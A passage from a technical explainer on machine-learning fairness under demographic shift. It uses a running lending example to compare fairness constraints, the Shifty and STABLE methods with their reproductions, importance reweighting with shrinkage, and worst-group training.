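With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives missing, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on only about 64% of minority cases. Even with 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model was closer to the best classifier when no more than 20% of those positives were missing. A constraint adds estimation error because the algorithm must estimate each group's error rates from the same sample. When the bias is mild, that error can outweigh the benefit.

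Tests with real labels are scarcer because they require data with both a biased and a more accurate label for the same people. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 students that included human judges' predictions of their school performance and their actual results. They trained models on the judges' predictions and measured accuracy against the actual results. They argue that removing bias from a model's predictions lowers its accuracy against biased labels but need not lower it against better ones. The dataset is small, and they expect some bias to remain in the actual results. But this design does not require researchers to construct the target, unlike the resampled COMPAS and Adult tests.

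### Is the best target model fair?

Every recovery result above assumes that the best model for the target satisfies the constraint. Maity and colleagues call this assumption strong but necessary. It is necessary because training that considers only fair models cannot return an unfair one. Their argument that it is also realistic relies on research in computer vision. Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial systems classified faces less accurately for some demographic groups, and Yang and colleagues studied a large image collection. Both papers recommended more representative training data to improve accuracy for under-represented groups. If a lack of data causes the accuracy gap between groups, the best model for a representative population should have little or no gap.

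This supports the assumption when the groups are equally easy to predict and one of them has too little data. But more data can lower a group's risk without making it equal to that of other groups. In the lender's smaller group, where only half repay, outcomes may be harder to predict from a credit file.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on the fairness criterion. The lender's model satisfies equalized odds but fails risk parity, so if it is the best model for the target, only a risk-parity constraint would exclude it. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that a model can achieve both maximum accuracy and fairness only when group and label are independent. This cannot apply to every criterion, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds at any prevalence. For an imperfect model, though, differences in prevalence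 alone often break the assumption.

Akpinar and colleagues tested this by varying the majority's prevalence while keeping the minority's at 50%. Equalized-odds training recovered the best classifier when the two prevalences were equal. When they differed, it generally failed to, even with 30,000 training examples, because the best classifier itself violated equalized odds. The best classifier also violated equalized odds when the groups had different rates of label noise.

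Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal prevalence with a narrower argument than Maity and colleagues' appeal to representative data. They point to alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but for which their arrest rates differ greatly. In those cases, independent evidence about the true rates supports the assumption. A lender would need similar evidence, such as repayment records for a random sample of applicants it approved without using a model.

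The source data alone can sometimes rule out the assumption but cannot establish it. Favier and colleagues derive tests for whether a dataset could have come from a population in which both groups have the same rate of positive labels. In one of their toy datasets, 71% of men and 27% of women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate is positive and every man with only a bachelor's degree is negative, so if mislabelling depends only on sex and true label, none of the men's labels can be wrong. Two thirds of the women with doctorates are positive, so mislabelling can have hidden at most a third of the women's positives. The true rate for women is then at most 41%, so mislabelling cannot explain the whole gap.

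No such test exists for missing records. Favier and colleagues prove that some pattern of missing records can always make the data consistent with equal rates. A lender whose archive shows fewer repayers in one group cannot tell from the archive whether records of repayers are missing or the group repays less often.

A lender that doubts the assumption can still use the weaker comparison in Theorem 3.2. Maity and colleagues extend it to any number of groups: the constraint improves accuracy for every target mix at which the constrained model has the lower weighted risk. For risk parity, this means

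$$\sum_a P_t(A=a)\,\tilde R_a > R_F.$$

The lender can estimate all the risks on held-out source data and needs to know only the target's group mix. The comparison requires loss equality for the two models but does not require the best target model to be fair.

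## How can a fairness guarantee be made to survive a demographic shift?

A lender that trains a model under a fairness constraint still does not know how likely the model is to be unfair, because a model that looks fair on the training sample may be unfair in the population behind it. A demographic shift can also make the model unfair. Giguere and colleagues designed Shifty to limit the total chance of unfairness from both sources, assuming that only the proportions of the shifting attribute $T$ change.

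### What Shifty promises

The user first chooses a fairness measure and a tolerance, such as a gap in approval rates of at most 10 points between two races. A model is unfair if it exceeds the tolerance on the target. The user also chooses a probability $\delta$. If $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, the guarantee is

$$P\big(a(D)\text{ is unfair on the target}\big)\le\delta.$$

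The probability refers to the random draw of the training data. If 100 lenders each drew their own sample from the same source and ran Shifty with $\delta=0.05$, on average no more than five would get an unfair model.

Some of the 100 lenders might get no model, because Shifty can return "no solution found". This answer counts as fair, since a lender without a model cannot use it to treat anyone unfairly. An algorithm that always gave this answer would therefore satisfy the guarantee but be useless. The failure rate is also measured across all 100 lenders, so unfair models can be more common among the models that Shifty does return. If only 10 lenders get a model and 4 of those models are unfair, the failure rate is 4%, which is within the limit, but a lender with one of the 10 models has a 40% chance that it is unfair.

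Algorithms that offer this kind of guarantee are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Earlier Seldonian algorithms assumed that the source and the target were the same population. Shifty keeps their structure and changes the test a model has to pass.

### Choosing a model and testing it

Shifty first splits the training data into two parts, one for choosing a candidate model and the other for testing whether that candidate is fair. If it used the same records for both, the search would favour models that happened to look fair on those records, and the test would be too lenient.

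The goal of the candidate search is to find an accurate model that also seems likely to pass the test. A model whose gap is barely within the tolerance is a poor choice, because a small sample could not show that it is fair.

The fairness test then computes a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's unfairness. Shifty returns the candidate if the bound is within the tolerance and "no solution found" otherwise. It can return an unfair model only if the bound is below the model's true unfairness, which should happen with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee does not depend on how well the search worked, although a bad search reduces accuracy or produces more refusals.

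The test needs only the candidate's average results in the test data when there is no shift, but when there is one, it must estimate those averages for a population from which the lender has no records.

### Reweighting the test

Let $H$ be any quantity that depends on a person's features, label and fairness attribute, such as 1 if the model approves them and 0 if it does not. Let $C$ be a condition, such as belonging to race a. The lender wants the target average $\mathbb{E}_t[H\mid C]$. Giguere and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives it as a weighted average over the source:

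$$\mathbb{E}_t[H\mid C]=\mathbb{E}_s[\varphi(T)\,H\mid C],\qquad \varphi(k)=\frac{P_t(T=k\mid C)}{P_s(T=k\mid C)}.$$

The derivation takes four steps.

| $\mathbb{E}_t[H\mid C]$ equals | Why |
|---|---|
| $\sum_k P_t(T=k\mid C)\,\mathbb{E}_t[H\mid C,T=k]$ | Any average is a weighted sum of the averages within categories |
| $\sum_k P_t(T=k\mid C)\,\mathbb{E}_s[H\mid C,T=k]$ | **Distribution equality**: within each value of $T$, source and target are the same |
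| $\sum_k P_s(T=k\mid C)\,\varphi(k)\,\mathbb{E}_s[H\mid C,T=k]$ | **Every category must occur in training**: the weight divides by $P_s(T=k\mid C)$ |
| $\mathbb{E}_s[\varphi(T)\,H\mid C]$ | The first step in reverse, on the source |

The requirement in the third row applies within $C$. A lender whose records include women, but no women of race a, cannot estimate race a's approval rate in a target population that includes such women.

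The weight still contains an unknown, the target proportion of each category within $C$. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the proportions of $T=k$ in the whole source and the whole target. Bayes' rule gives

$$P_t(T=k\mid C)=\frac{q_k\,P_t(C\mid T=k)}{\sum_j q_j\,P_t(C\mid T=j)}=\frac{q_k\,P_s(C\mid T=k)}{\sum_j q_j\,P_s(C\mid T=j)},$$

where the second equality uses distribution equality again. Dividing by the same expression for the source leaves

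$$\varphi(k)=\frac{q_k}{p_k}\cdot\frac{P_s(C)}{\sum_j q_j\,P_s(C\mid T=j)}.$$

The first factor is the change in the category's overall proportion. The second is the same for every category and makes the weights average 1 among the people who satisfy $C$.

Take the earlier example in which men go from 50% to 80% of applicants and race is independent of sex. The second factor is then 1, so men get a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$ and women a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$. With these weights, the source records for race a (40% of men approved and 20% of women) give the target rate found earlier:

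$$0.5\times1.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.4\times0.2=0.36.$$

The second factor matters when race and sex are related. Suppose that 30% of men and 20% of women belong to race a. Men then make up 60% of race a on the source, and as the share of men among applicants rises, race a grows from 25% to 28% of applicants. The weights become 1.43 for men and 0.36 for women, and the approval rate for race a rises from 32% to 37.1%. A lender that kept the weights of 1.6 and 0.4 would instead estimate 41.6%.

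### How much data the test needs

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. After weighting, an approved man counts as 1.6 in the average, an approved woman as 0.4 and a refused applicant as 0. For race a, the variance of these values is 0.40, compared with 0.21 for unweighted approvals. The lender therefore needs almost twice as many records from that race to estimate the group's target approval rate as precisely as its source rate.

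Shifty obtains its bounds from Student's t-test, which uses the sample's mean and variance. To bound a gap, one can compute a lower and an upper limit for each race's approval rate and take the largest gap those limits allow. If $\delta=0.05$, each of the four limits can have a 1.25% chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%.

In race b the model approves 30% of men and 30% of women, so the true gap on the target is six points. We assume the test data match the true rates exactly.

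| Test records per race | Limits for race a | Limits for race b | Largest gap allowed by the limits | Result with a tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32.8% to 39.2% | 27.2% to 32.8% | 12.0 points | No solution found |
| 5,000 | 34.0% to 38.0% | 28.2% to 31.8% | 9.8 points | Model returned |

For the 80% rule, the smallest ratio consistent with the limits is the lower limit for one race divided by the upper limit for the other. With 5,000 records per race, this is 28.2 divided by 38.0, or 74%, so the model fails even though its true ratio, 30 to 36, or 83%, satisfies the rule. By the same calculation, the lender would need about 40,000 records from each race before this model could pass. If the search for candidate models takes the test into account, it will usually select one with a wider margin, even if that model is less accurate.

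### When the lender does not know the new mix

If the user gives an interval for each proportion, Shifty computes the upper bound for every allowed mix and uses the largest. The bound at the true mix is valid with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the largest bound is at least as high. The guarantee therefore holds for any mix in the intervals, with no correction for the number of mixes.

The test is stricter when the guarantee must cover a range of possible shifts. Suppose the lender knows only that men will make up between 70% and 90% of applicants. At 90%, the model's gap is eight points and the weights are more unequal, at 1.8 and 0.2. With 5,000 records per race, the upper bound on the gap at that share is 12.3 points. The model that passed for a known share of 80% now fails, even if the share turns out to be 80%.

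Finding the largest bound for two categories means searching along a line. With more categories, the search covers many combinations of proportions, and a numerical search that misses the worst combination gives a bound that is too low.

The guarantee is also approximate, because the t-test is exact only for normally distributed data and weighted approvals take just three values in this example. Averages of many such values are close to normal, so the error should be small in large samples, but it can matter when a group is small or an outcome is rare. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the values, would remove this approximation but widen the margin, from 2.0 points to 3.3 for race a with 5,000 records.

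The weights are also estimates, because in practice the lender takes $p_k$ and $P_s(C\mid T=k)$ from its data, but the t-test treats them as exact. The user's proportions may also be wrong, and more training data would not reveal this. If the lender prepares for 80% men and the true share is 90%, a model that passed with a predicted gap of six points has a gap of eight.

### Shifty's experiments

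Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult census data, which cover 48,842 people, and on records of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, where the task was to predict students' later success from their entrance exams. On each dataset they used two fairness measures, demographic parity and disparate impact (the ratio behind the 80% rule), and tested known and unknown shifts. They ran the experiments over 25 trials with $\delta=0.05$.

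Shifty was compared with four alternatives. The Seldonian algorithms run a similar fairness test without allowing for a shift, so comparing them with Shifty shows what Shifty's weights contribute. Fairlearn is an open-source toolkit for training under fairness constraints. Fairness Constraints limits the association between a person's group and their distance from the model's decision boundary. RFLearn is meant to keep a model fair when the training sample is biased.

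Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, within the 5% limit on failures, while the existing methods often produced unfair models. This failure is expected in theory for the Seldonian algorithms, because their test can correctly approve a model for the source population but doesn't account for the target's demographic mix.

Twenty-five trials are too few to confirm a 5% limit in any one setting. An algorithm that failed 11% of the time would still pass all 25 trials about one time in 20. Shifty's proof and its consistent results across settings support its guarantee better than any single failure rate does.

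### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two teams repeated the experiments in 2023. For *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) ran the original code with small adjustments, which took 80 hours. The original paper reported its results only in graphs, so the team could compare the two sets of results only approximately. They published their own raw numbers.

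Buchner and colleagues' results supported Shifty's fairness guarantee under both known and unknown shifts, but they could not confirm that, given enough data, Shifty is as accurate as other methods. They also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the paper, and the paper's first author had not replied to their questions by the time they published.

Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and optimisers, so a gap in accuracy might come from either of these rather than from the fairness test. The original version of Shifty relied on CMA-ES, which tries many sets of model parameters and moves towards the better ones. This avoids computing gradients, but Buchner and colleagues point out that it takes more time, computing power and data. They therefore accept that Shifty works with any type of model in theory, but not necessarily in practice.

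The other team, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), published *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*. They added another dataset and a different classifier, and according to the notes released with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model. It was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness algorithms. They treat this as strong support for a claim of "minor" loss, whereas Buchner and colleagues tested a claim of no loss. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat.

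Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning "no solution found" as the training data grow. There is a theoretical reason to expect it to stop, because the margins in the fairness test shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. But if every reasonably accurate model exceeds the tolerance on the target, more data will only make the test more certain to reject these models.

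### Demographic parity as a stable approval rate

In September 2026, Taturyan and colleagues instead defined a model as fair if its overall results stay the same when the mix of groups changes.

For demographic parity, the argument takes one line. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be a model's approval rates in two groups, and let $\pi$ be group 1's share of the population. If only the mix changes, the overall approval rate is

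$$\Phi(\pi)=(1-\pi)r_0+\pi r_1=r_0+\pi(r_1-r_0).$$

The overall approval rate, plotted against the smaller group's share, is a straight line whose slope is the gap between the groups' approval rates. The line is flat exactly when the gap is zero, so a model satisfies demographic parity if and only if its overall approval rate is the same for every mix of the groups. For the lender's original model, the overall rate falls by 17.5 percentage points as the smaller group's share rises from 0% to 100%.

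The same reasoning applies to other criteria if a different mix changes. Equality of opportunity holds exactly when the overall true positive rate does not depend on the groups' shares among people who would repay. Equalized odds also requires that the overall false positive rate not depend on the groups' shares among defaulters. Taturyan and colleagues include individual fairness too, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In that case, each person's features change instead of the group mix, and a fair model's prediction can change at most in proportion to how much the features change.

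Parity says nothing about how high the approval rate should be. A model that approves 20% of both groups satisfies it, as does one that approves 90% of both. Taturyan and colleagues therefore add a target rate $\tau$, and require the approval rate to stay near $\tau$ across a range of mixes. They draw $\pi$ at random from that range and limit the average squared distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\Phi(\pi)-\tau)^2\big]=(r_1-r_0)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)+\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Phi(\pi)]-\tau\big)^2.$$

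The first term on the right is large when the groups' approval rates differ, and the second is large when the average approval rate is far from the target, so limiting their sum limits both gaps.

Suppose the lender sets the limit at $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$. Neither term can exceed it, so the gap between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$, and the average rate is within $\varepsilon$ standard deviations of $\pi$ from the target. For any particular mix $\pi'$,

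$$|\Phi(\pi')-\tau|\le\varepsilon\Big(\mathrm{sd}(\pi)+\big|\pi'-\mathbb{E}[\pi]\big|\Big).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and mixes spread evenly between 5% and 95%, the approval rate stays within about 0.7 points of the target for any mix in that range. Their theorem adds terms for sampling error, which shrink as the data grow. The lender does not need to know the target mix, as long as it lies in the range.

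The difference between this and ordinary fairness constraints is smaller than Taturyan and colleagues suggest. They say ordinary constraints do not stop the approval rate from drifting as the mix changes, but in their own formula the drift is proportional to the gap, so any constraint that limits the gap to one point also limits the drift to one point over the entire range of mixes. Their approach does add control over the level of the approval rate, but a lender could get a similar result by constraining both the gap and the overall approval rate on the source, since the two together fix where the line lies.

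### How STABLE trains a model

The STABLE method draws 30 group mixes from the chosen range and fits a logistic regression for each, using training data reweighted to match that mix. It then measures every model's approval rate at 60 mixes, again by reweighting, and looks for the weighted average of the models that has the lowest estimated loss within the limit above. This search is a second-order cone program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

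Adding two models, one that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone, guarantees that a solution exists. The right mixture of the two approves each applicant with probability $\tau$, which is perfectly stable and ignores the applicants' features.

That solution can greatly reduce accuracy. If all 30 regressions favour the same group, no average of them has a gap near zero, and STABLE can meet a strict limit only by relying on the two constant models. On Adult, this made accuracy fall sharply under demographic parity. Taturyan and colleagues fixed the problem by adding 20 regressions trained on data in which they had flipped some of one group's labels, which gave STABLE a wider range of gaps to combine. On COMPAS, the extra models lowered accuracy under the strictest demographic-parity limits, so the researchers did not use them for that dataset.

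Even with this fix, STABLE lost more accuracy on Adult than the other leading methods when the demographic-parity limit was strict. Under equality of opportunity, the methods in the main comparison on Adult were within half a percentage point of one another. Accuracy was highest when the target rate $\tau$ was close to the unconstrained model's own rate, and it fell to that of a constant classifier for extreme targets.

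STABLE did best on the measure it was designed for. On both Adult and COMPAS, its approval or true positive rates stayed closest to the target when Taturyan and colleagues reweighted the test data to represent populations with only one group.

### Shifty and STABLE compared

Taturyan and colleagues also ran the version of Shifty for unknown shifts. It achieved small gaps between groups, but its accuracy was up to 30 points lower than the unconstrained model's on Adult and stayed near 50% on COMPAS. At some tolerances on these datasets, it returned no solution in up to five of ten runs, and they discarded those runs.

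These losses are far larger than the 3% that Agafonov and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Taturyan and colleagues tested strict tolerances, down to half a percentage point. If a model approves exactly 30% of each group, showing that its gap is below one point takes about 42,000 test records from each group in the simple, unweighted version of the fairness test. The whole Adult dataset has fewer than 49,000 records. A model that approves only 1% of each group needs about 2,000 from each, because nearly everyone receives the same decision and the approval rates vary little between samples. Strict tolerances and limited data therefore push Shifty strongly toward nearly constant models.

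The comparison also barely tests Shifty's main advantage. Taturyan and colleagues vary the mix of the protected groups themselves, but Shifty's weights matter most when a different attribute shifts, a case STABLE's guarantee doesn't cover. Shifty isn't designed to keep the overall approval rate near a target, so it was bound to do badly on that measure unless its rate happened to be close to the target.

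Which method runs faster depends on the dataset. Under demographic parity, a typical run on Adult took 178 seconds with Shifty and about 10 with STABLE, but on a larger dataset Shifty took 39 seconds and STABLE took 248.

### From California to eleven other states

That larger dataset is ACS Income, drawn from the 2018 American Community Survey. Taturyan and colleagues trained income-prediction models on data from 80,000 people in California and tested them on data from 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white. Unlike the tests on Adult and COMPAS, this one used real differences between populations.

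The table gives the results under demographic parity with a tolerance of one percentage point. "Constrained training" is the Agarwal algorithm that Maity and colleagues used, and "post-processing" adjusts a model's predictions after training. The last column shows how much the rate of positive predictions would change as the white share went from 0% to 100%, based on a straight line fitted through the states.

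| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between groups | Largest distance from the target rate | Change with white share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points | 4.1 points |
| Constrained training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points | 14.6 points |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points | 21.7 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points | 6.7 points |
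| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points | 4.2 points |

STABLE came closest to the target rate in its worst state. It was also closest under equality of opportunity, where its true positive rate stayed within 3.0 points of the target, compared with gaps of up to 14.2 points for constrained training and 60.5 for Shifty.

Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the shift did not fit the assumption exactly, and the last column shows how far off it was. If only the racial mix had differed between states, the change with white share would equal the gap between the groups. The change was more than five times the gap for post-processing and only a third of the gap for the unconstrained model. People of the same race must therefore differ between states in ways that affect the predictions. The change was also smaller for the unconstrained model than for STABLE, although the unconstrained model's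 gap was more than twice as wide.

STABLE's average gap of 5.2 points was also well above the tolerance. With 80,000 training records, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an excess of that size. STABLE's theorem gives no guarantee when the distributions within groups change, so the good results on the target rate are evidence that the method withstood this particular change, not that the guarantee held.

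Only Shifty kept the average gap within the tolerance, and it returned a solution in 59 of its 60 runs on this dataset. But its low accuracy and its distance from the target rate are what one would expect from a model that makes the same prediction for nearly everyone. Such a model has a small gap in almost any population, whether or not distribution equality holds.

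## Is it better to reweight the groups than to constrain the model?

A lender that knows the group mix of its future applicants can train for that mix by giving more weight to records from groups that are under-represented in the source. If loss equality holds and data are unlimited, no fairness constraint can produce a model that is more accurate on the target than this one. A constraint is more useful when the lender does not know the mix, when some labels are wrong, or when it wants equal treatment for its own sake.

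### Training for the target mix

Give every record from group $a$ the weight $w(a)=P_t(A=a)/P_s(A=a)$, its group's target share divided by its source share. For any candidate model, with $\ell$ short for $\ell(h(X),Y)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_s[w(A)\,\ell]=\sum_a P_s(A=a)\,\frac{P_t(A=a)}{P_s(A=a)}\,\mathbb{E}_s[\ell\mid A=a]$$

$$=\sum_a P_t(A=a)\,\mathbb{E}_t[\ell\mid A=a]=\mathbb{E}_t[\ell].$$

The source shares cancel, and by loss equality each group's source risk equals its target risk. The weighted average loss on the training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's target risk if every group in the target also occurs in the source. For the lender's original model and an even target mix, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, and the weighted risk is $0.8\times0.625\times12.5\%+0.2\times2.5\times15\%=13.75\%$, as before.

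The proof does not assume distribution equality. In the savings example, where approvals changed but risks did not, the weights would still give the correct target risk for every classifier. But they would give the wrong approval rates, so the reweighted fairness test in the previous section needed the stronger assumption.

With unlimited data, weighted training finds the candidate model with the lowest target risk. Adding a fairness constraint can only remove candidates from that search. This makes no difference if the best model is already fair, but otherwise the constraint excludes it, as it would exclude the third model compared earlier, which was best for an even mix.

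But that model still has an eight-point gap between the groups. If the lender objects to the gap, it will need to do more than reweight the groups.

A constraint can also require less knowledge. Under risk parity, the fair models rank in the same order whatever the target mix, so the lender need not know the mix. The difference is larger when the archive is missing repayers from one group. Group weights would scale up that group's remaining repayers and its defaulters equally, leaving their proportions wrong. To correct them, the lender would have to weight each combination of group and label, which requires knowing how many repayers are missing. Training under equalized odds does not require that number, although it recovers the best model only under the conditions given earlier. Group weights also do not correct for repayers mislabelled as defaulters, a problem that equality of opportunity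 can sometimes overcome.

### The cost of large weights

Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, 900 from the larger group and 100 from the smaller, and expects an even mix of the two groups. The weights are $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ for the larger group and $0.5/0.1=5$ for the smaller. The 100 records from the smaller group supply half the total weight, so chance features of those people have a large effect on the model.

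The effective sample size measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted records that would estimate an average equally well, if losses vary by the same amount in both groups:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times0.56^2+100\times5^2}\approx360.$$

(The calculation uses the unrounded weight, 5/9.) Collecting more records from the larger group barely helps, because with only 100 from the smaller group, the effective sample size for an even mix cannot exceed 400.

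A smaller weight would reduce the variance but would train the model for the wrong mix. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out the best compromise for a simple linear regression. Their two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts, and the model must use one intercept for both. Let $\lambda$ be the smaller group's share of the total training weight, $p$ and $q$ its shares of the source and target, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of records from the smaller and larger groups. With $d$ features, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a difference of $\delta$ between the intercepts, the expected squared error on the target is approximately

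$$\sigma^2+\delta^2\big[q(1-\lambda)^2+(1-q)\lambda^2\big]+\sigma^2(d+1)\left[\frac{\lambda^2}{n_0}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_1}\right].$$

The second term is smallest at the target share, $\lambda=q$. The third is smallest at the source share, $\lambda=p$, and its bracket is one divided by the effective sample size. The sum is smallest at a point between them:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{q+\eta p}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{\delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right).$$

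For the lender's 1,000 records, with 50 features and $\sigma=\delta=1$, the best share is about 36%, below the target's 50%. The expected error, excluding unavoidable noise, is 0.46 without weights, 0.39 with full weights and 0.36 with the compromise. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the best share rises to 48%.

Most models have no such formula. For these, Holstege and colleagues hold back some of the training data, train a model with one set of weights, and measure its loss on the held-out records with full target weights. They then adjust the training weights to reduce that loss and repeat.

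They added this procedure to five existing methods on three benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA (photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or do neither). In 12 of the 15 cases, the accuracy measure they were optimising showed a statistically significant improvement at the 10% level. Only five gains exceeded 1%, and the largest was 5.61%. On CelebA, the benefit was greatest when they kept about a tenth of the data. It was smaller at a twentieth, probably because the held-out set was then too small to choose weights reliably.

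### A shrinkage rule

Asiaee and Aryan, in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, extend the compromise to other models. They bound the trained model's expected excess risk on the target by

$$C_{\text{bias}}(\lambda-q)^2+C_{\text{var}}\left(\frac{\lambda^2}{n_0}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_1}\right).$$

The value of $\lambda$ that minimises this bound is

$$\lambda^*=(1-\gamma)q+\gamma p,\qquad \gamma=\frac{C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0+1/n_1)}{C_{\text{bias}}+C_{\text{var}}(1/n_0+1/n_1)}.$$

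They call this shrinkage because it pulls the weights back from the target mix towards the source mix. It has the same form as the regression result, with $\eta=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. When the constants are written out, most of them cancel, leaving

$$\eta=\frac{4L^2}{G^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right).$$

$L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the model's parameters change. $G$ measures how much the parameter changes that would reduce each group's risk differ at the target optimum. If they do not differ, the same model suits both groups, the mix causes no bias, and it is best not to reweight.

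The result assumes distribution equality and a known target mix. It also requires a loss that is convex and smooth in the model's parameters, with a bounded slope, and a strongly convex penalty on the parameters. Logistic regression with bounded features and a penalty on large coefficients meets the loss and penalty requirements. The theorem does not cover accuracy, because zero-one loss does not meet the requirements for the loss.

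The rule is "optimal" only in that it minimises an upper bound on the risk, and it may not minimise the risk itself. The proof also bounds the effect of estimation error by a squared distance, which assumes that the target risk has zero gradient at the best model for $\lambda$. In general it does not, so the proof omits a first-order term that could matter. The regression result does not rely on this step and supports the same form of compromise, at least in that simple setting.

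In practice, Asiaee and Aryan choose $\gamma$ by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeping the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out data. They do not calculate it from the constants.

The synthetic test used 2,000 records, 10% of them from the smaller group, and target data split evenly between the two groups. The average log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, was lowest with partial weights ($\lambda\approx0.30$), at 0.542, compared with 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights. Full weights therefore did worse than none, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.04.

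The tests on real records used subsampling to create the shift, again with an even target mix. The table gives accuracy on the target, averaged over 20 runs.

| Data | Smaller group's share of training data | No weights | Full weights | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Adult | 10% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Adult, 1,000 records | 1% | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |
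| Adult, 500 records | 1% | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Adult, 200 records | 1% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |

Full weights helped when the smaller group made up 10% of the data and did harm when it made up 1%. With 500 records, five of them from women, the effective sample size under full weights is about 20. Shrinkage avoided most of that harm, but in the 1% tests it was never more than 0.2 points better than using no weights. With 200 records, about two of them from women, it was slightly worse than using no weights.

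### Measuring what fairness costs

The main purpose of *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* is to improve how researchers measure how much a fairness constraint increases risk. It defines the price of fairness as the target risk of the best fair model minus that of the best model overall, which can never be negative. But researchers usually compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one trained on the source mix. If that mix is wrong for the target, the constrained model may have lower target risk because the unconstrained model is poor.

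The three models from the earlier example show how this happens. At an even mix, the model that suits the source has a risk of 20%, the fair model 18% and the best model 17%. Fairness seems to lower the risk by two points if we compare the fair model with the first, but it raises the risk by one point if we compare it with the best.

Maity and colleagues found that the constraint beat unweighted training on rebalanced COMPAS and Adult data. This doesn't establish that it would also beat training weighted for the rebalanced population. But for a lender that does not know the mix of groups in its target population, the unweighted model may be the relevant comparison.

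Asiaee and Aryan demonstrate the effect on 1,000 Adult records, 5% of them from women, with a target population split evenly between women and men. Training with a penalty for unequal rates of positive predictions gave an accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 74.8% for the unweighted model and 77.5% with shrinkage.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The unweighted model reached 82.3% in the paper's other test with 1,000 Adult records, even though women made up only 1% of that training set, and the paper does not explain the difference. Also, only the reweighted model corrects for the wrong training mix, so the constrained model's 1.3-point deficit combines the effects of the fairness constraint and the wrong mix.

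A cleaner comparison corrects both models for the group mix. With 30% women in the training data, the constrained model scored 4.1 points below the unconstrained one on Adult when neither was corrected (78.8% against 82.9%) and 4.5 points below when both were (78.6% against 83.1%). Leaving the mix uncorrected therefore understated the loss from the constraint by only 0.4 points.

### When the target mix is unknown

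Without a target mix, the lender cannot calculate the weights. It can instead look for the model whose risk is lowest under the worst possible mix. If $q_a$ is group $a$'s share of the target, loss equality gives a target risk of $\sum_a q_aR_a(h)$. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the largest group risk, and it reaches that value when the whole population belongs to the worst-off group:

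$$\max_q\sum_a q_aR_a(h)=\max_a R_a(h).$$

Preparing for every mix of groups therefore means minimising the highest group risk. This is called worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied it to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

Worst-group training can be too cautious. In the three-model example, the highest group risk is 30% for the unconstrained model, 21% for the third model and 18% for the fair model. Worst-group training therefore chooses the fair model, although the third model has a lower overall risk than the fair one whenever the majority supplies more than 37.5% of applicants. If the lender knew that the majority would supply between 50% and 80% of applicants, it would need to check only those two ends, because each model's risk changes in a straight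 line between them. Over that range, the third model's risk is at most 17%, compared with 18% for the fair model and at most 20% for the unconstrained one.

In this example, worst-group training happened to choose a model with equal group risks, but it isn't designed to equalize them. If one model has risks of 12.5% and 15% and another has 15.5% for both groups, worst-group training would choose the first, whereas risk parity permits only the second.

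When the risk set is convex, the two approaches differ only if no candidate model has a lower risk for the group that worst-group training leaves worse off. This is the case described earlier, in which risk parity can only raise the other group's risk. If some model did have a lower risk for the worse-off group, the lender could use it for a small, randomly chosen share of applicants. That would lower the highest risk, so worst-group training would not have selected the original model.

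Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If the loss on every record is close to zero, so is every weighted average of those losses, and changing the weights has little effect. This problem affects both importance weighting and worst-group training.

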